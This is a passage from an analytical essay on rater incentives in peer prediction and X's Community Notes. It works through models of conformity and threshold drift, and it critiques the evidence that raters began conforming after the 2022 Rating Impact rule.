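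Early experiments disagreed about whether people find these equilibria. In 2014, Gao, Mao and colleagues ran the first controlled online experiment on peer prediction, reported in *Trick or Treat*, and found that paid workers could coordinate on an uninformative equilibrium under some rules. In another experiment that year, Boi Faltings and others found that simple scoring rules encouraged effort and that workers did not seem to coordinate in this way.

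Strangers may not need to discuss a plan to coordinate their reports, because they can all base them on the same feature of the item. Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025), in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, point out that people grading essays could base their reports on something as trivial as the first word. For people rating notes, a more natural cue is whether a note links to official statistics. If they all go by that cue, they will agree perfectly. Their ratings will also vary from note to note, so they will look much more like judgement than the same rating for every note would.

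### How a threshold drifts

Raters' impressions come in many shades, and this creates a problem that the two-signal condition misses. Frongillo and colleagues imagine graders who each form a fine-grained impression of an essay but can report only "high" or "low". Grader i's signal is

X_i = Z + Z_i

where Z is the same for everyone who reads the essay and Z_i is that grader's own noise. Both follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The teacher announces a threshold of 0.1, so graders are meant to report "high" if their signal is above 0.1.

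If graders knew only which side of the threshold they were on, output agreement would favour honest reports. A grader above the threshold would put the chance that a peer is also above it at about 64%, and a grader below it would put the chance that a peer is also below it at about 69%.

But consider a grader whose signal is 0.11. On average, half of any signal is noise that peers don't share, so this grader's best guess of a peer's signal is 0.055. The peer's signal varies around that guess with a variance of 1.5, of which 0.5 is the remaining uncertainty about Z and 1 is the peer's own noise. The chance that the peer exceeds the threshold is

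1 − Φ((0.1 − 0.055) / √1.5) ≈ 0.485

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The grader therefore gives a peer only about a 48% chance of reporting "high" and does better by reporting "low", contrary to the teacher's instructions.

The same reasoning applies to everyone with a signal between 0.1 and 0.2. Reporting "high" pays only if half your signal is above the threshold that other people use, so your best cutoff is always twice theirs. Once graders have moved to 0.2, the best cutoff is 0.4, and so on. If they all moved together, the reports would soon say almost nothing about the essays:

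| Threshold in use | Share of essays graded "high" |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47% |
| 0.2 | 44% |
| 0.4 | 39% |
| 0.8 | 29% |
| 1.6 | 13% |
| 3.2 | 1% |

Frongillo and colleagues expect a slower drift, because graders just above the threshold have the most to gain from switching. They suggest the threshold could move from 0.1 to 0.13 and then to 0.16. In their simplified model, if a tenth of graders adopt the best cutoff in each round, the threshold rises by 10% a round and passes 3.2 after 37 rounds. Eventually everyone reports "low" whatever they read, even though each step was only a small adjustment to what others were doing.

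A threshold of exactly 0 is the exception, because twice 0 is 0. A grader with a signal of 0.11 then estimates that a peer has about a 52% chance of being above the threshold, so the grader does better by reporting honestly. But this equilibrium is unstable. If graders behave as though the threshold were 0.01, the threshold will drift upwards, and if they behave as though it were −0.01, it will drift downwards until everyone reports "high". A teacher who doesn't know the exact distribution of graders' impressions is unlikely to keep the threshold at 0.

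More careful graders would slow the drift without stopping it. If ρ is the correlation between two graders' signals, the best cutoff is the current cutoff divided by ρ. In the example, ρ is 0.5, so the best cutoff is twice the current one. If ρ were 0.9, it would be only 11% higher.

The result depends on the shape of the distribution. Frongillo and colleagues also tried signals with two peaks, as if most essays were either clearly strong or clearly weak. When the peaks were far enough apart, a threshold between them became stable, because few graders had impressions close to it and the rest could be fairly sure that their peers agreed. So a reward for agreement could work well for notes that are obviously useful or obviously bad. It is least reliable for borderline notes, where a platform has the most to learn from another opinion.

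Community Notes doesn't announce a numerical threshold, but raters still have to decide how good a note must be before they call it helpful. If they believe that others are slightly stricter, the reward for agreement gives them a reason to become stricter too. They can check how strict others are using the ratings that X publishes.

### Why agreement rules elicit common knowledge

Waggoner and Chen prove more generally that output agreement always has an equilibrium in which people give the correct answer based on their common knowledge alone. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. In the ESP Game, "bird" is a safe answer if both players can recognise a bird and both know this about each other. Two birdwatchers shown a woodcock can't safely answer "woodcock" unless each knows that the other is a birdwatcher.

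One of their examples shows how much knowledge this can waste. It uses abstract symbols, but the same probabilities work for two fact-checkers, Ana and Tom, who examine a chart. The chart has a 40% chance of being genuine, a 35% chance of being an altered version of a real chart, and a 25% chance of being invented along with its source. Ana can tell whether a chart is fake but not how it was faked. Tom only looks up the source, so he recognises an invented chart but can't tell an altered one from a genuine one. They each answer "genuine" or "fake" and earn a point if they agree.

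If Tom is honest, he says "genuine" whenever the source exists, because the chart is then 53% likely to be genuine. When Ana sees that a chart is fake, she works out that there is a 58% chance it is an altered chart, which Tom will call genuine, so she says "genuine" too. She also says "genuine" when the chart is genuine, so she says it every time. Tom can follow this reasoning, and his best reply is to say "genuine" every time as well, even when he has found that the source doesn't exist.

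Ana and Tom end up calling every chart genuine, although 60% are fake. When a chart's source is invented, both are certain that the chart is fake, but they still call it genuine because Ana doesn't know that Tom knows. In the common-knowledge equilibrium, they wouldn't use what they found either. Their only common knowledge is the starting odds, so they would call every chart fake.

Waggoner and Chen show that this kind of reasoning leads people to the common-knowledge answer if they report an average, such as the number of cells in a microscope image, and lose points according to the squared distance between their reports. They prove that no such guarantee is possible when the question asks for the most likely category, which is closer to a rater's choice between Helpful and Not Helpful.

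Waggoner and Chen also give the best theoretical defence of output agreement. They prove that, without a way to verify answers, no rule can be guaranteed to elicit more than common knowledge unless it assumes something about what people know and how their knowledge is related. Uninformative equilibria are also almost impossible to avoid without verification. Critics of consensus-based auditing therefore can't just ask for a scoring formula that always rewards the truth. Researchers' rules for repairing output agreement all depend on further assumptions or an independent check.

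### Predicting the consensus without having to match it

*Incentives for Truthful Reporting in Crowdsourcing* (Kamar and Horvitz, 2012) introduces a consensus prediction rule, which pays workers according to how well their reports help to predict the consensus that everyone else would reach. The system converts each report into a forecast of that consensus and scores the forecast, rather than paying the worker for matching the group's answer.

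Take the earlier case in which 80% of notes are good and raters are 75% accurate, and suppose the group is large and honest enough to be right almost every time. The system forecasts a 92% chance that the group will approve the note if a rater reports "good", and a 57% chance if the rater reports "poor". A rater who saw "poor" also believes the chance is 57%, so an honest report produces the forecast they would have made themselves. If the penalty is the squared error of the forecast, their expected penalty is 0.24 for reporting "poor" and 0.37 for reporting "good". Plain matching would instead favour reporting "good", which has a 57% chance of agreeing with the group.

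Kamar and Horvitz score a worker's report against a consensus that excludes that report. Otherwise an influential person could make the outcome fit their own report. Miller and colleagues give the example of an admissions committee member who can veto a candidate, and so can always agree with the final decision by giving a negative rating. On X, by contrast, the provisional status used to judge a rater depends partly on that rater's own rating.

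The guarantee holds only under demanding assumptions. The task must have a correct answer. The system needs accurate models of how likely each answer is and how workers tend to report, and the workers must know these models too. Each worker reports once on a task and considers only the payment for that task. Even then, honesty is a worker's best strategy only if the other workers are honest. *Incentives and Truthful Reporting in Consensus-centric Crowdsourcing* (2012), a longer account of the work, tested the rule on noisy real-world data where the shared-knowledge assumption might not hold. It found that the rule still promoted truthful reporting and was fairer than scoring a worker against one peer, who might be wrong.

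X's audits count matches with the verdict without adjusting for how predictable the verdict was. This makes them much closer to output agreement, and Kamar and Horvitz's result gives no reason to expect that they encourage honest reports.

### From two people to a platform

Combining many ratings into a platform's verdict doesn't remove the incentive to conform. In the example with 80% good notes and 75% accurate raters, someone who saw "poor" has a 46% chance of matching a single honest peer by reporting it, and a 43% chance of matching a large honest majority. The chance is lower with the majority because it is less likely to make the same mistake as the rater. In the threshold example, if the target is the majority of a very large group, the grader with a signal of 0.11 has about a 47% chance of matching it by reporting "high", and the best cutoff is still twice the one in use.

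Volunteers who are rewarded for agreement may also care about getting the notes right. Midjord and colleagues studied this mixture of motives in a committee that votes by majority. In their main example, each member gains 100 if the committee decides correctly and another 1 if their own vote is correct. One option is four times as likely as the other to be correct at the outset, and each member gets a private signal that is 75% accurate. If members cared only about the committee's decision, a large committee would almost certainly get it right. With the extra payment of 1, everyone in a large enough committee ignores their signal and votes for the option that was more likely at the outset. A single vote hardly ever decides the result in a large group, so the 1 that always depends on a member's own vote influences that vote more than the 100 does.

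This payment rewards members for being right, so it might seem safer than X's reward for matching the verdict. In *Majority rule when voters like to win*, Callander (2008) studied an incentive closer to X's, the desire to vote for the winner. He found several equilibria. In most of them the group pooled voters' information poorly, and in some it used that information to choose the worse candidate.

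There are two reasons to think raters on Community Notes will do better than this. First, a note can get a verdict after about ten ratings, so one person has a real chance of affecting it, though Midjord and colleagues find that committees of fewer than thirty can still fail completely. Second, and more importantly, some people dislike giving a rating they don't believe, whatever happens to the note. That motive doesn't shrink as the group grows, and these models leave it out.

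The bridging algorithm also rules out the crudest uninformative equilibrium, in which everyone rates every note Helpful. X's model would attribute much of the approval to raters' general tendency to approve, so probably no note would reach the 0.40 threshold. Without verdicts, no rater would gain standing. Agreement on a superficial cue is harder to rule out. If raters in both camps favour notes with official links, those notes will have the cross-party support that the algorithm rewards.

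X rewards raters with access to writing and influence, and the size of this incentive varies between raters. Miller and colleagues allow for points that bring privileges or prestige, but they assume that each extra point is worth the same. With a cutoff, the value of a match depends on how close the rater's score is to it. A rater who has matched 80 of 100 verdicts could miss the next 21 and still have a helpfulness score above the 0.66 cutoff, so they lose nothing for now by dissenting honestly. A rater with 14 matches out of 20 would stay above the cutoff after one miss but fall below it after a second.

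Close to the cutoff, even the two-signal condition is too weak. A rating tends to raise a score of 0.66 only if it has more than a 66% chance of matching the verdict. If a rater thinks a note has between a 34% and a 66% chance of ending up Helpful, given that it gets a verdict, either rating will lower their score on average. A rater who cared only about staying above the cutoff would skip the note.

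## What does a platform measure once raters lean towards the expected verdict?

In the models in the previous section, raters choose between an honest report and a dishonest one. Raters can also compromise, for example by rating a note a little more kindly than they think it deserves because they expect it to pass. Alimohammadi and colleagues model this compromise and work out what X would infer from the resulting ratings. They accept X's main premise, that each note has an underlying helpfulness which raters perceive with some error, and ask whether X could still recover that helpfulness from the ratings when raters are also trying to match the verdict.

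### A compromise between opinion and forecast

Call the rater's private signal x, the consensus they anticipate m, and their report a. The rater picks the a that maximises

U(a) = −(ρ/2)(a − x)² − ((1 − ρ)/2)(a − m)²

The rater loses utility by straying from their own opinion and by straying from the verdict they expect. The weight ρ, which has nothing to do with the correlation of the same name in the previous section, says how much their own opinion matters to them. It runs from 0 to 1, and at 1 the report is truthful. Utility is highest where its slope is zero:

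ρ(x − a) + (1 − ρ)(m − a) = 0

which gives

a = ρx + (1 − ρ)m

Suppose ρ is 0.6, and a rater privately scores a note at 0.2 but expects the group to settle on 0.9. The rater's best report is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.48. The rater would lose 0.098 in utility by reporting honestly, 0.147 by conforming fully, and 0.059 by reporting 0.48.

A second rater whose opinion of the same note is 0.7, and who has the same forecast, reports 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.78. The two raters' opinions differ by 0.5 but their reports differ by only 0.3, because each report is six-tenths of the rater's opinion plus the same 0.36. When raters share a forecast, the difference between their reports is ρ times the difference between their opinions.

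### The effect on the helpfulness score

If everyone reports truthfully, X can in principle recover each note's helpfulness by averaging. Across many raters, random errors and differences in leniency cancel, so the average rating of note n approaches

μ + i_n + f̄g_n

where f̄ is the mean rater factor. Subtracting μ, the average over all notes, leaves i_n + f̄g_n. The extra term arises because one camp is larger than the other, so the average rater has a political leaning of their own. With f̄ at 0.2 and a note factor of 0.5, it adds 0.1, enough to make a note with a true helpfulness of 0.35 look like one of 0.45.

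Alimohammadi and colleagues assume that the platform knows f̄. It can estimate g_n from the difference between the two camps' ratings of the note, and then subtract f̄g_n from its estimate of i_n. (The last line of their proof adds this term, which must be a slip.) After the subtraction, the estimate is consistent, meaning that it converges to the true i_n as the numbers of raters and notes grow.

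Consistency guarantees little about a note with few ratings. If one honest rating is typically off by 0.3, an average of ten is still off by about 0.09.

When ρ is below 1, averaging no longer removes the forecast, because raters share it. Let δ_n be the forecast's error, m_n − (μ + i_n). After the same corrections, the estimate approaches

i_n + (1 − ρ_n)δ_n − D

where ρ_n is the weight raters give their own opinion on that note, and D is the average of (1 − ρ)δ over all notes. A million more raters wouldn't help, since they would bring the same forecast with them.

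In the table, ρ is 0.6, μ is 0.17 and neither note divides the camps. Raters are too pessimistic about one note and too optimistic about the other, and their errors average to zero across the platform.

| Note | True i_n | Average opinion | Expected consensus | Average report | Estimated i_n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underrated | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| Overrated | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.43 |

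X's threshold is 0.40, so it would show the worse note and withhold the better one.

According to the paper's theorem, the estimate is wrong for at least one note whenever raters conform. By the formula, this is true only if their forecasts miss by different amounts on different notes, which is surely the usual case. If raters expected every note to score 0.1 too high, every report would rise by 0.04, and X would attribute the rise to a general tendency to approve. Perfect forecasts would cause no bias either.

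### How a mild dissenter joins the majority

Alimohammadi and colleagues also find that conformity makes the minority look smaller. In their theory the majority has positive factors and the minority negative ones. The platform's estimate of a rater's factor is on average

w f_u + (1 − w)f̄

where w is the average of ρ over notes, weighted by the square of each note's factor. (They write c for the mean factor f̄, but also use the letter for a note's controversy and for a change of scale.)

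Because of the weighting, conformity on divisive notes affects w far more than conformity on other notes. Suppose half of all notes have factors of magnitude 0.2 and a ρ of 0.9, and the other half have factors of magnitude 0.8 and a ρ of 0.5. The plain average of ρ is 0.7, but w is only 0.52.

Take f̄ = 0.2 and w = 0.6. A rater whose true factor is −0.10 has an estimated factor of 0.6 × (−0.10) + 0.4 × 0.2 = +0.02, and so appears to belong to the majority. The same happens to everyone between zero and

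−f̄(1 − w)/w = −0.2 × 0.4/0.6 ≈ −0.13

A firm dissenter with a true factor of −0.5 gets an estimated factor of −0.22, which is still in the minority but appears much milder. If true factors are spread evenly from −0.6 to 1.0, the minority is estimated at 29.2% of raters when it is really 37.5%. But if the two camps sit in tight clusters far from zero, hardly any raters are placed on the wrong side.

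This result is more fragile than the one about helpfulness. In the calculation, conformity shrinks each rater's distance from the mean, but the platform adds back the mean at its full size. If the mean shrank too, the estimate would be w f_u, and every minority rater would stay on the minority side. Alimohammadi and colleagues also assume that the platform knows the true note factors. X has to infer both rater and note factors from the same ratings, and if ρ is the same for every note, either weaker rater factors or weaker note factors would fit those ratings equally well.

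There is a more natural way to get the same formula. Suppose raters expect the consensus to lean as the average rater does, so that they forecast μ + i_n + f̄g_n. The partisan part of each report is then

ρf_u g_n + (1 − ρ)f̄g_n = (ρf_u + (1 − ρ)f̄)g_n

The rater at −0.10, a mild dissenter, would now rate notes exactly as someone at +0.02 would, and so has started to behave like the majority. The paper rules this case out by assuming that the forecast is independent of the note factor. On a platform that counted simple majorities, though, the obvious forecast would be that the larger camp's view wins. This forecast is less obvious on Community Notes, because a note that pleases only the larger camp usually gets no verdict. Raters who understand the bridging algorithm therefore have less reason to side with the majority.

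### Does conformity grow with controversy?

In the model, raters put less weight on their own opinion as a note becomes more controversial. Alimohammadi and colleagues call this plausible, and for some notes it is. For example, a minority rater may feel much more pressure over a note about an election than over one about a film's release date.

X's rules have the opposite effect, because its audits ignore ratings on notes that never get a verdict, and notes on divisive subjects often never get one. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti analysed 1.9 million notes with 135 million ratings and conclude that the algorithm under-moderates polarising content by design. An extreme example is the false rumour that Spencer Pratt had received none of 24,000 votes in a ballot drop in the Los Angeles mayoral race. DiResta counts fifty notes written to debunk it, none of which reached consensus (*Why X's Community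 Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, 2026).

A rater who knew that undecided notes don't count would multiply the penalty for disagreement by the chance of a verdict. Suppose ρ would be 0.6 if a verdict were certain. If the chance of a verdict were only 10%, the weight on the rater's own opinion would be 0.6/(0.6 + 0.04), or about 0.94. Conformity would then be weakest on the most divisive notes, which count most towards w. If the two values of ρ in the earlier example are swapped, w rises from 0.52 to 0.88, and only minority raters between −0.03 and zero would appear to switch.

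The assumption isn't settled, even though many raters probably don't know the rule and some notes on divisive subjects do get verdicts. A better version of the model would separate how divisive a note is from how likely it is to get a verdict.

### A smooth penalty for a rule with steps

In the model, the penalty for missing the consensus by 0.4 is four times the penalty for missing it by 0.2. In X's audits, however, a rating either matches the verdict or doesn't, and the resulting score matters mainly at a cutoff, such as the five points newcomers need before they can write notes. A comment in Community Notes' published scoring code describes another cutoff as the minimum for how often "a rater must predict the eventual outcome".

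The squared penalty may make conformity look more universal than it is. Squaring a small departure from honesty makes the penalty tiny, so the gain in agreement outweighs it. Everyone in the model therefore shades their report at least slightly whenever ρ is below 1 and they expect to disagree. If people instead felt a fixed discomfort about saying anything they didn't believe, many would not shade their reports at all.

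Raters on X also have only three ratings to choose from, while the proofs concern reports that can take any value. If the earlier raters, with opinions of 0.2 and 0.7, each picked the nearest available rating, their honest ratings would be 0 and 0.5, and their strategic ratings 0.5 and 1. Both ratings move towards the expected verdict but stay half a point apart. The shrinkage would reappear, at least roughly, over many ratings of varied notes.

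The result about helpfulness holds even if not everyone compromises. Suppose a random 60% of raters are always honest and the other 40% always report the expected consensus. The average report on each note is the same as if everybody had a ρ of 0.6, so the helpfulness score has the same bias. But the picture of the raters would be quite different, because honest dissenters would still stand apart from the majority, while the conformists' ratings would reveal almost nothing about their own views.

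### Who bothers to rate?

The proofs assume that the platform observes each possible rating with the same probability. Real raters choose which notes to rate, and the audit gives them a reason to choose strategically. If critics who expect to lose stay silent, the share of helpful ratings rises even though every rating X receives is truthful. So the guarantee for honest raters can fail even when ρ = 1.

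People also recruit others to vote on notes. In one of the Telegram campaigns that Columbia Journalism Review describes, a post's author asked more than 160,000 subscribers to vote down a note that had already become Helpful, and the note lost that status after about a day. Alimohammadi and colleagues' model does not include raters who join because of the verdict.

### If the forecasts are good

In the model, the anticipated consensus is fixed and need not match the actual average report, but raters who keep getting it wrong would presumably learn. Suppose they forecast each kind of note from the average report on similar notes the week before, and begin 0.2 too high. At a ρ of 0.6, the average report is 0.08 too high in the first week and 0.032 too high in the second, and the error soon disappears. As long as ρ is above zero, the only forecast of the average report that can come exactly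 true is the honest average. This is a strong reason not to assume that conformity must corrupt the score.

It depends on raters forecasting a score, though, and the audits compare them with a verdict. The overrated note from the table has a true helpfulness of 0.35. If everyone expects no verdict, they have nothing to conform to, so they rate honestly and the note stays below 0.40. If everyone expects it to become Helpful, which they treat as a consensus of 1, their average report is 0.6 × 0.52 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.71. The estimated helpfulness is then 0.54 and the note passes, so either forecast comes true. With these numbers, any note with a true helpfulness between about 0.11 and 0.40 could pass or fail depending on what raters expect, so predicting every verdict correctly doesn't prove that the verdicts were right.

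Verdicts also change over time. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) reports that 30.2% of displayed notes later lose their Helpful status. This has much to do with who rates the notes. When the algorithm was rerun without raters of dissimilar viewpoint, estimated helpfulness rose more for the notes that had lost the status than for the others. A forecast based on a note's early supporters could therefore be accurate at first but wrong within a week.

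An imperfect forecast can still improve the score when ratings are scarce, because it may contain information such as how notes citing the same source have fared. Suppose each rater's own judgement typically misses by 0.3, the forecast they share typically misses by 0.2, and the two errors are unrelated. With five raters, the average of honest reports misses by about 0.13, and the average of reports that compromise between judgement and forecast misses by 0.11. With nine raters, the two averages are equally accurate. With a hundred, honest reports miss by 0.03 and compromises by 0.08, because the shared error never averages out. A little conformity might therefore be harmless on notes with few ratings.

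Even perfect forecasts would not preserve the disagreement between raters. If everyone's forecast is exactly μ + i_n, a report becomes

μ + i_n + ρ(h_u + f_u g_n + error)

The helpfulness term is unchanged, but every term that differs between raters is multiplied by ρ, which can affect which notes X shows. If ρ is 0.6 and the fit assigns the shrinkage to the notes, a note with a true factor of 0.7 would get an estimated factor of 0.42. The note would then fall within X's limit of 0.5 for Helpful notes, which it would have exceeded on honest ratings.

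## Did Community Notes raters conform after the 2022 rule change?

Ratings on Community Notes changed in the autumn of 2022 in several ways that strategic conformity could explain. But much else changed at the same time, and most of the raters whose behaviour seemed to shift were not yet subject to the new rule, Rating Impact, which Twitter had introduced in September. Alimohammadi and colleagues compared ratings from before and after 1 October, using data from June 2022 to May 2023. The public data include every rating but not the rater and note factors, so the researchers estimated these by running the platform's December 2022 code for each week on all ratings up to that week.

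If raters lean towards the verdict they expect, minority raters should look more like the majority, and people's viewpoints should explain less of how they rate. Both of these happened:

| Measure | Before 1 October | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of raters on the minority side | 41.6% | 36.2% |
| Minority raters' average distance from zero | 0.522 | 0.413 |
| Correlation between predicted alignment and ratings (1,202 continuing raters) | 0.792 | 0.525 |
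| First notes that became Helpful, controversial topics | 6.1% | 12.6% |
| First notes that became Helpful, other topics | 6.2% | 19.9% |
| Squared error when predicting next week's ratings | 0.093 | 0.163 |

### The shrinking minority

New arrivals don't directly explain why the minority's share shrank. People who joined between October and the end of December split almost evenly between the two sides, so they should have increased it. However, the starting share depends on who is in the sample. In a cohort of 1,052 early raters that the study uses for another test, 354 were on the minority side before October, or 34% rather than 41.6%. The fall in minority raters' average distance from zero is also uncertain, because the reported intervals of ±0.177 and ±0.215 are wider than the change.

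A rater's factor can change even if the rater does nothing differently. The model predicts ratings partly from i_n + f_u g_n, and for any number k

i_n + f_u g_n = (i_n − k g_n) + (f_u + k) g_n

The algorithm could therefore move every rater by k along the line of disagreement, adjust the notes' helpfulness scores to compensate, and predict exactly the same ratings. Only the penalty on large values fixes the position of zero, and the best position may change when new raters and notes enter the data. The algorithm would then place raters near the middle on the opposite side, even if their views had not changed.

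Alimohammadi and colleagues partly address this by comparing early raters, who were active before October, with newcomers. For each person, they used the first estimate after 1 October and the first after 1 January. Early raters moved 0.049 towards the majority on average, while newcomers moved 0.003 away from it. If the whole line had shifted, both groups would have moved equally. The minority's share fell from 31.4% to 24.8% among early raters and from 50.3% to 49.5% among newcomers. When the researchers used a May 2025 version of the code, the fall among early raters was 3.0 points instead of 6.6.

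Better measurement could produce the same pattern. Suppose a quarter of early raters truly belong to the minority, but the algorithm has too few ratings to place everyone correctly and puts one rater in eight on the wrong side. It will estimate the minority at

0.25 × 7/8 + 0.75 × 1/8 ≈ 31%

As ratings accumulate and the mistakes disappear, the estimate falls to 25%. In an evenly split group, the mistakes cancel out and the estimate stays at 50%. These figures are very close to the reported ones, although nobody in the example changes how they rate. One in eight is probably too high an error rate for people with long records, so such mistakes may explain only part of the shift.

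The researchers also tested for a sudden change in the shape of the distribution. For each week, they calculated a number that is about one third for a bell curve and higher for a distribution with two peaks. At the cutoff it dropped by 0.022 for raters and 0.010 for notes, so the two camps became slightly less distinct. But each week's factors come from all the ratings since the programme began, so one week of different behaviour could hardly move them. A large batch of new raters could change the distribution at once, because each new rater adds a point to it.

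### Did viewpoint matter less?

For the correlation test, Alimohammadi and colleagues used ratings from August to December by 1,202 people who rated notes both before and after the cutoff. For each rating, they multiplied the rater's factor by the note's factor to predict how well the note suited the rater's viewpoint. The correlation between this product and the actual rating fell by 0.267 after the cutoff. When they shuffled the ratings between the two periods 1,000 times, very few shuffles produced a difference that large (p = 0.004).

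The fall in the correlation is a more direct sign of conformity, because partisans who try to match a verdict supported by both sides will rely less on their own viewpoint. But the correlation could also fall because the algorithm had overfitted the earlier data. It chooses the factors that best reproduce the ratings, so the factor for a note with few ratings will reflect their quirks as well as any real disagreement. The same product will look less accurate once there are more ratings to reproduce. The correlation declined steadily after October, which would fit either gradual learning by raters or a gradual build-up of data.

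The test may also rest on surprisingly few ratings. In a regression on the same data, the estimated average rating for a note with no viewpoint effect has a standard error of 0.039. Because ratings run from 0 to 1, a few hundred independent ratings before October would be enough for that precision, and tens of thousands would give a much smaller error. The shuffling test also treats every rating as independent, although many come from the same people or concern the same notes, which makes the p-value too small.

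### Easy topics and hard ones

A rater can also protect their record by choosing notes with a predictable outcome. Alimohammadi and colleagues sorted notes by topic and measured how often the first note on a post became Helpful. The share rose for both controversial and uncontroversial topics, but more for uncontroversial ones. Comparing the 12 weeks on either side of the cutoff, they estimate that the gap widened by 8.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 16.1).

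This could have happened without conformity. According to the study, the platform relaxed its definition of Helpful around the same time, and a looser standard can affect two groups of notes differently. If 14% of notes on uncontroversial topics fell just short of the old standard, compared with 6% of notes on controversial topics, a new standard that accepted them all would widen the gap by 8 points even if every rating stayed the same. Notes on controversial topics may well have fewer near misses, because the bridging algorithm gives them little credit for support from only one side.

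The estimate also depends on a small number of uncontroversial notes. Before October, 6.2% of these notes became Helpful, with an interval from 2.7% to 13.8%. Five Helpful notes out of 80 would give those figures, and two more Helpful notes would have raised the share to 8.8%.

The topic labels are unreliable too. The main classifier, which relies on keywords, left 64% of notes without a topic. When both it and a language model assigned a topic, the topics matched only 11% of the time. Climate change is listed as uncontroversial, while the rivalry between the footballers Lionel Messi and Cristiano Ronaldo is listed as controversial.

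Still, the gap widened under every definition the researchers tried. One definition ignored topic and counted a note as controversial if its factor was among the 20% furthest from zero. The share of these notes rated Helpful fell from 14.3% to 8.0%, while the share for other notes rose from 13.1% to 26.5%. A looser standard alone wouldn't lower any group's share, but the 14.3% figure is so uncertain (7% to 33%) that the share for controversial notes may not have fallen.

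The best test of avoidance follows the same people over time. Among the 1,052 early raters, the share of minority raters' activity that went to controversial notes fell by 7.53 points relative to the majority's (p = 0.028). This comparison removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, including a general change in the supply of notes. Minority raters' total number of ratings rose by an estimated 14% relative to the majority's, though this could be chance (p = 0.055). If minority raters did become strategic, they seem to have moved to less controversial notes rather than rating less.

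But the two groups may have reacted differently to the US midterm elections and the sale of Twitter, which both fell in the 12 weeks after the cutoff. One group may have been more eager to rate notes about these events.

### Who had something to lose?

The September rule covered only new contributors until Twitter extended it to everyone on 21 December, and the threat of losing influence through the rater helpfulness score was older than either change. The table shows what raters could lose by failing to match verdicts:

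| Raters | June to September 2022 | October to 20 December | From 21 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined before the September rule | Influence | Influence | Influence and, unless exempt, permission to write |
| Joined under the September rule | Influence and permission to write, once they had joined | Influence and permission to write | Influence and permission to write |

The rules therefore did not change for most early raters on 1 October. The study describes them as users who experienced the policy change, and interprets their shift towards the majority as a sign that they became more strategic. But the extension came only 11 days before January, when the comparison of factors ends. The factors are calculated from everything a person has ever rated, so 11 days of different behaviour would barely affect them. The test of minority raters' topics has the same problem. Its 12 weeks after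 the cutoff end on 24 December, and most early raters in it were under no new requirement until the last few days.

The newcomers are a poor comparison group for the opposite reason. They couldn't write notes until they earned permission, so they had the strongest incentive to conform. If they conformed from their first rating, their factors would stay stable, as the study found, because there would be no honest period to compare with. Their even split between the two sides shows no sign of conformity, though they may also have been different kinds of people from the early raters.

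Early raters could have reacted to the score before it restricted them. In September, Twitter told contributors how to raise their Rating Impact, and some people care about any number attached to their account. The incentive was also easy to spot, and Social Media Today explained to readers that the rule encouraged them to rate notes the way the community would. Some raters may also have guessed that Twitter would extend the requirement. These motives are all possible, but they are weaker than the one proposed in the study, which is to avoid an immediate loss of writing access.

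The gap between controversial and uncontroversial topics was 8.8 points wider in the first 12 weeks after the cutoff than before October, and 11.9 points wider in weeks 13 to 26, when the requirement covered all contributors. This increase fits the real timetable better, since one would expect the effect to grow if more people came under pressure in December. However, the two estimates are too imprecise to tell apart.

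### Everything else that happened that autumn

The requirement was part of a larger relaunch, announced in September, in which Twitter said it would also admit bigger groups of contributors more often and show notes to more people. Notes became visible to users across the United States in early October, almost exactly at the study's cutoff. In late November, according to Gizmodo, Twitter changed the algorithm again to identify more low-quality notes and restrict the people who kept writing them. Twitter made notes visible worldwide on 11 December, Social Media Today reported.

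Meanwhile, Elon Musk bought Twitter at the end of October. Poynter (2022) counted 41 new notes a day in the five days before the purchase closed and 131 a day just afterwards. Dozens of the notes that became public after the purchase were about Birdwatch itself, one was about the vaccination status of a red panda at Toronto Zoo, and only one dealt with misleading information about voting. The study classes technology companies and "other" subjects as uncontroversial, which would probably cover most of these notes. If such notes were easy to approve, they would have raised the Helpful share for uncontroversial topics even if no raters behaved strategically.

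These changes are hard to separate in a before-and-after comparison because they all fall within three months. Some, such as the arrival of so many new minority raters, would push the results in the opposite direction from conformity. But a larger and less experienced group of raters, judging more notes on different subjects, could plausibly weaken the correlation between viewpoint and ratings and make ratings harder to predict.

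### Would conformity make ratings harder to predict?

For each week, Alimohammadi and colleagues used the factors estimated so far to predict the next week's ratings, including only raters and notes already in the data. The average squared error was 76% higher in the three months after the cutoff than in the three months before. They consider this consistent with strategic behaviour, but their own model mostly implies the reverse.

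In that model, a rater reports ρ times their own opinion plus 1 − ρ times the consensus they expect. Suppose the random part of an honest opinion has variance σ². Raters also differ a little in what they expect, and these differences have variance τ². The part of the forecast that everyone shares adds no error, because the algorithm can absorb it into the note's helpfulness score. If the two kinds of error are independent, the unpredictable part of a report has variance

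ρ²σ² + (1 − ρ)²τ²

With ρ = 0.6, σ = 0.3 and τ = 0.2, this comes to 0.039, compared with 0.090 for honest ratings. Conformity has cut the error by more than half, because people who all aim at the same target are easy to predict. The error rises only if

τ²/σ² > (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)

At ρ = 0.6 the right-hand side is 4, so raters' forecasts would have to be more than twice as scattered as their honest opinions.

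Prediction could still get worse for a while after raters start to conform, because the algorithm learned its factors from their earlier, more honest ratings, but this effect is probably too small to explain the increase in error. Before October, a typical minority rater's factor was 0.522 from zero and a typical note's was 0.451. Multiplying these shows that viewpoint moved the predicted rating by about 0.24. If raters suddenly gave their own opinion a weight of 0.6, the prediction would be off by 0.4 × 0.24, or roughly 0.09. That would add about 0.009 to the squared error, compared with the actual increase of 0.071.

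Growth in the data seems to explain the rise in prediction error better than conformity does. Raters who conform on some notes but not others would also be harder to predict, because the model gives each person a single factor. But the error on ratings that the algorithm had already seen rose even faster, by 117%, from 0.049 to 0.106. A model that could closely reproduce a small set of ratings will do worse when it has to fit many more people and subjects. The rise in prediction error is therefore weak evidence of conformity and may even count slightly against it.

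### What people do once they can see the verdict

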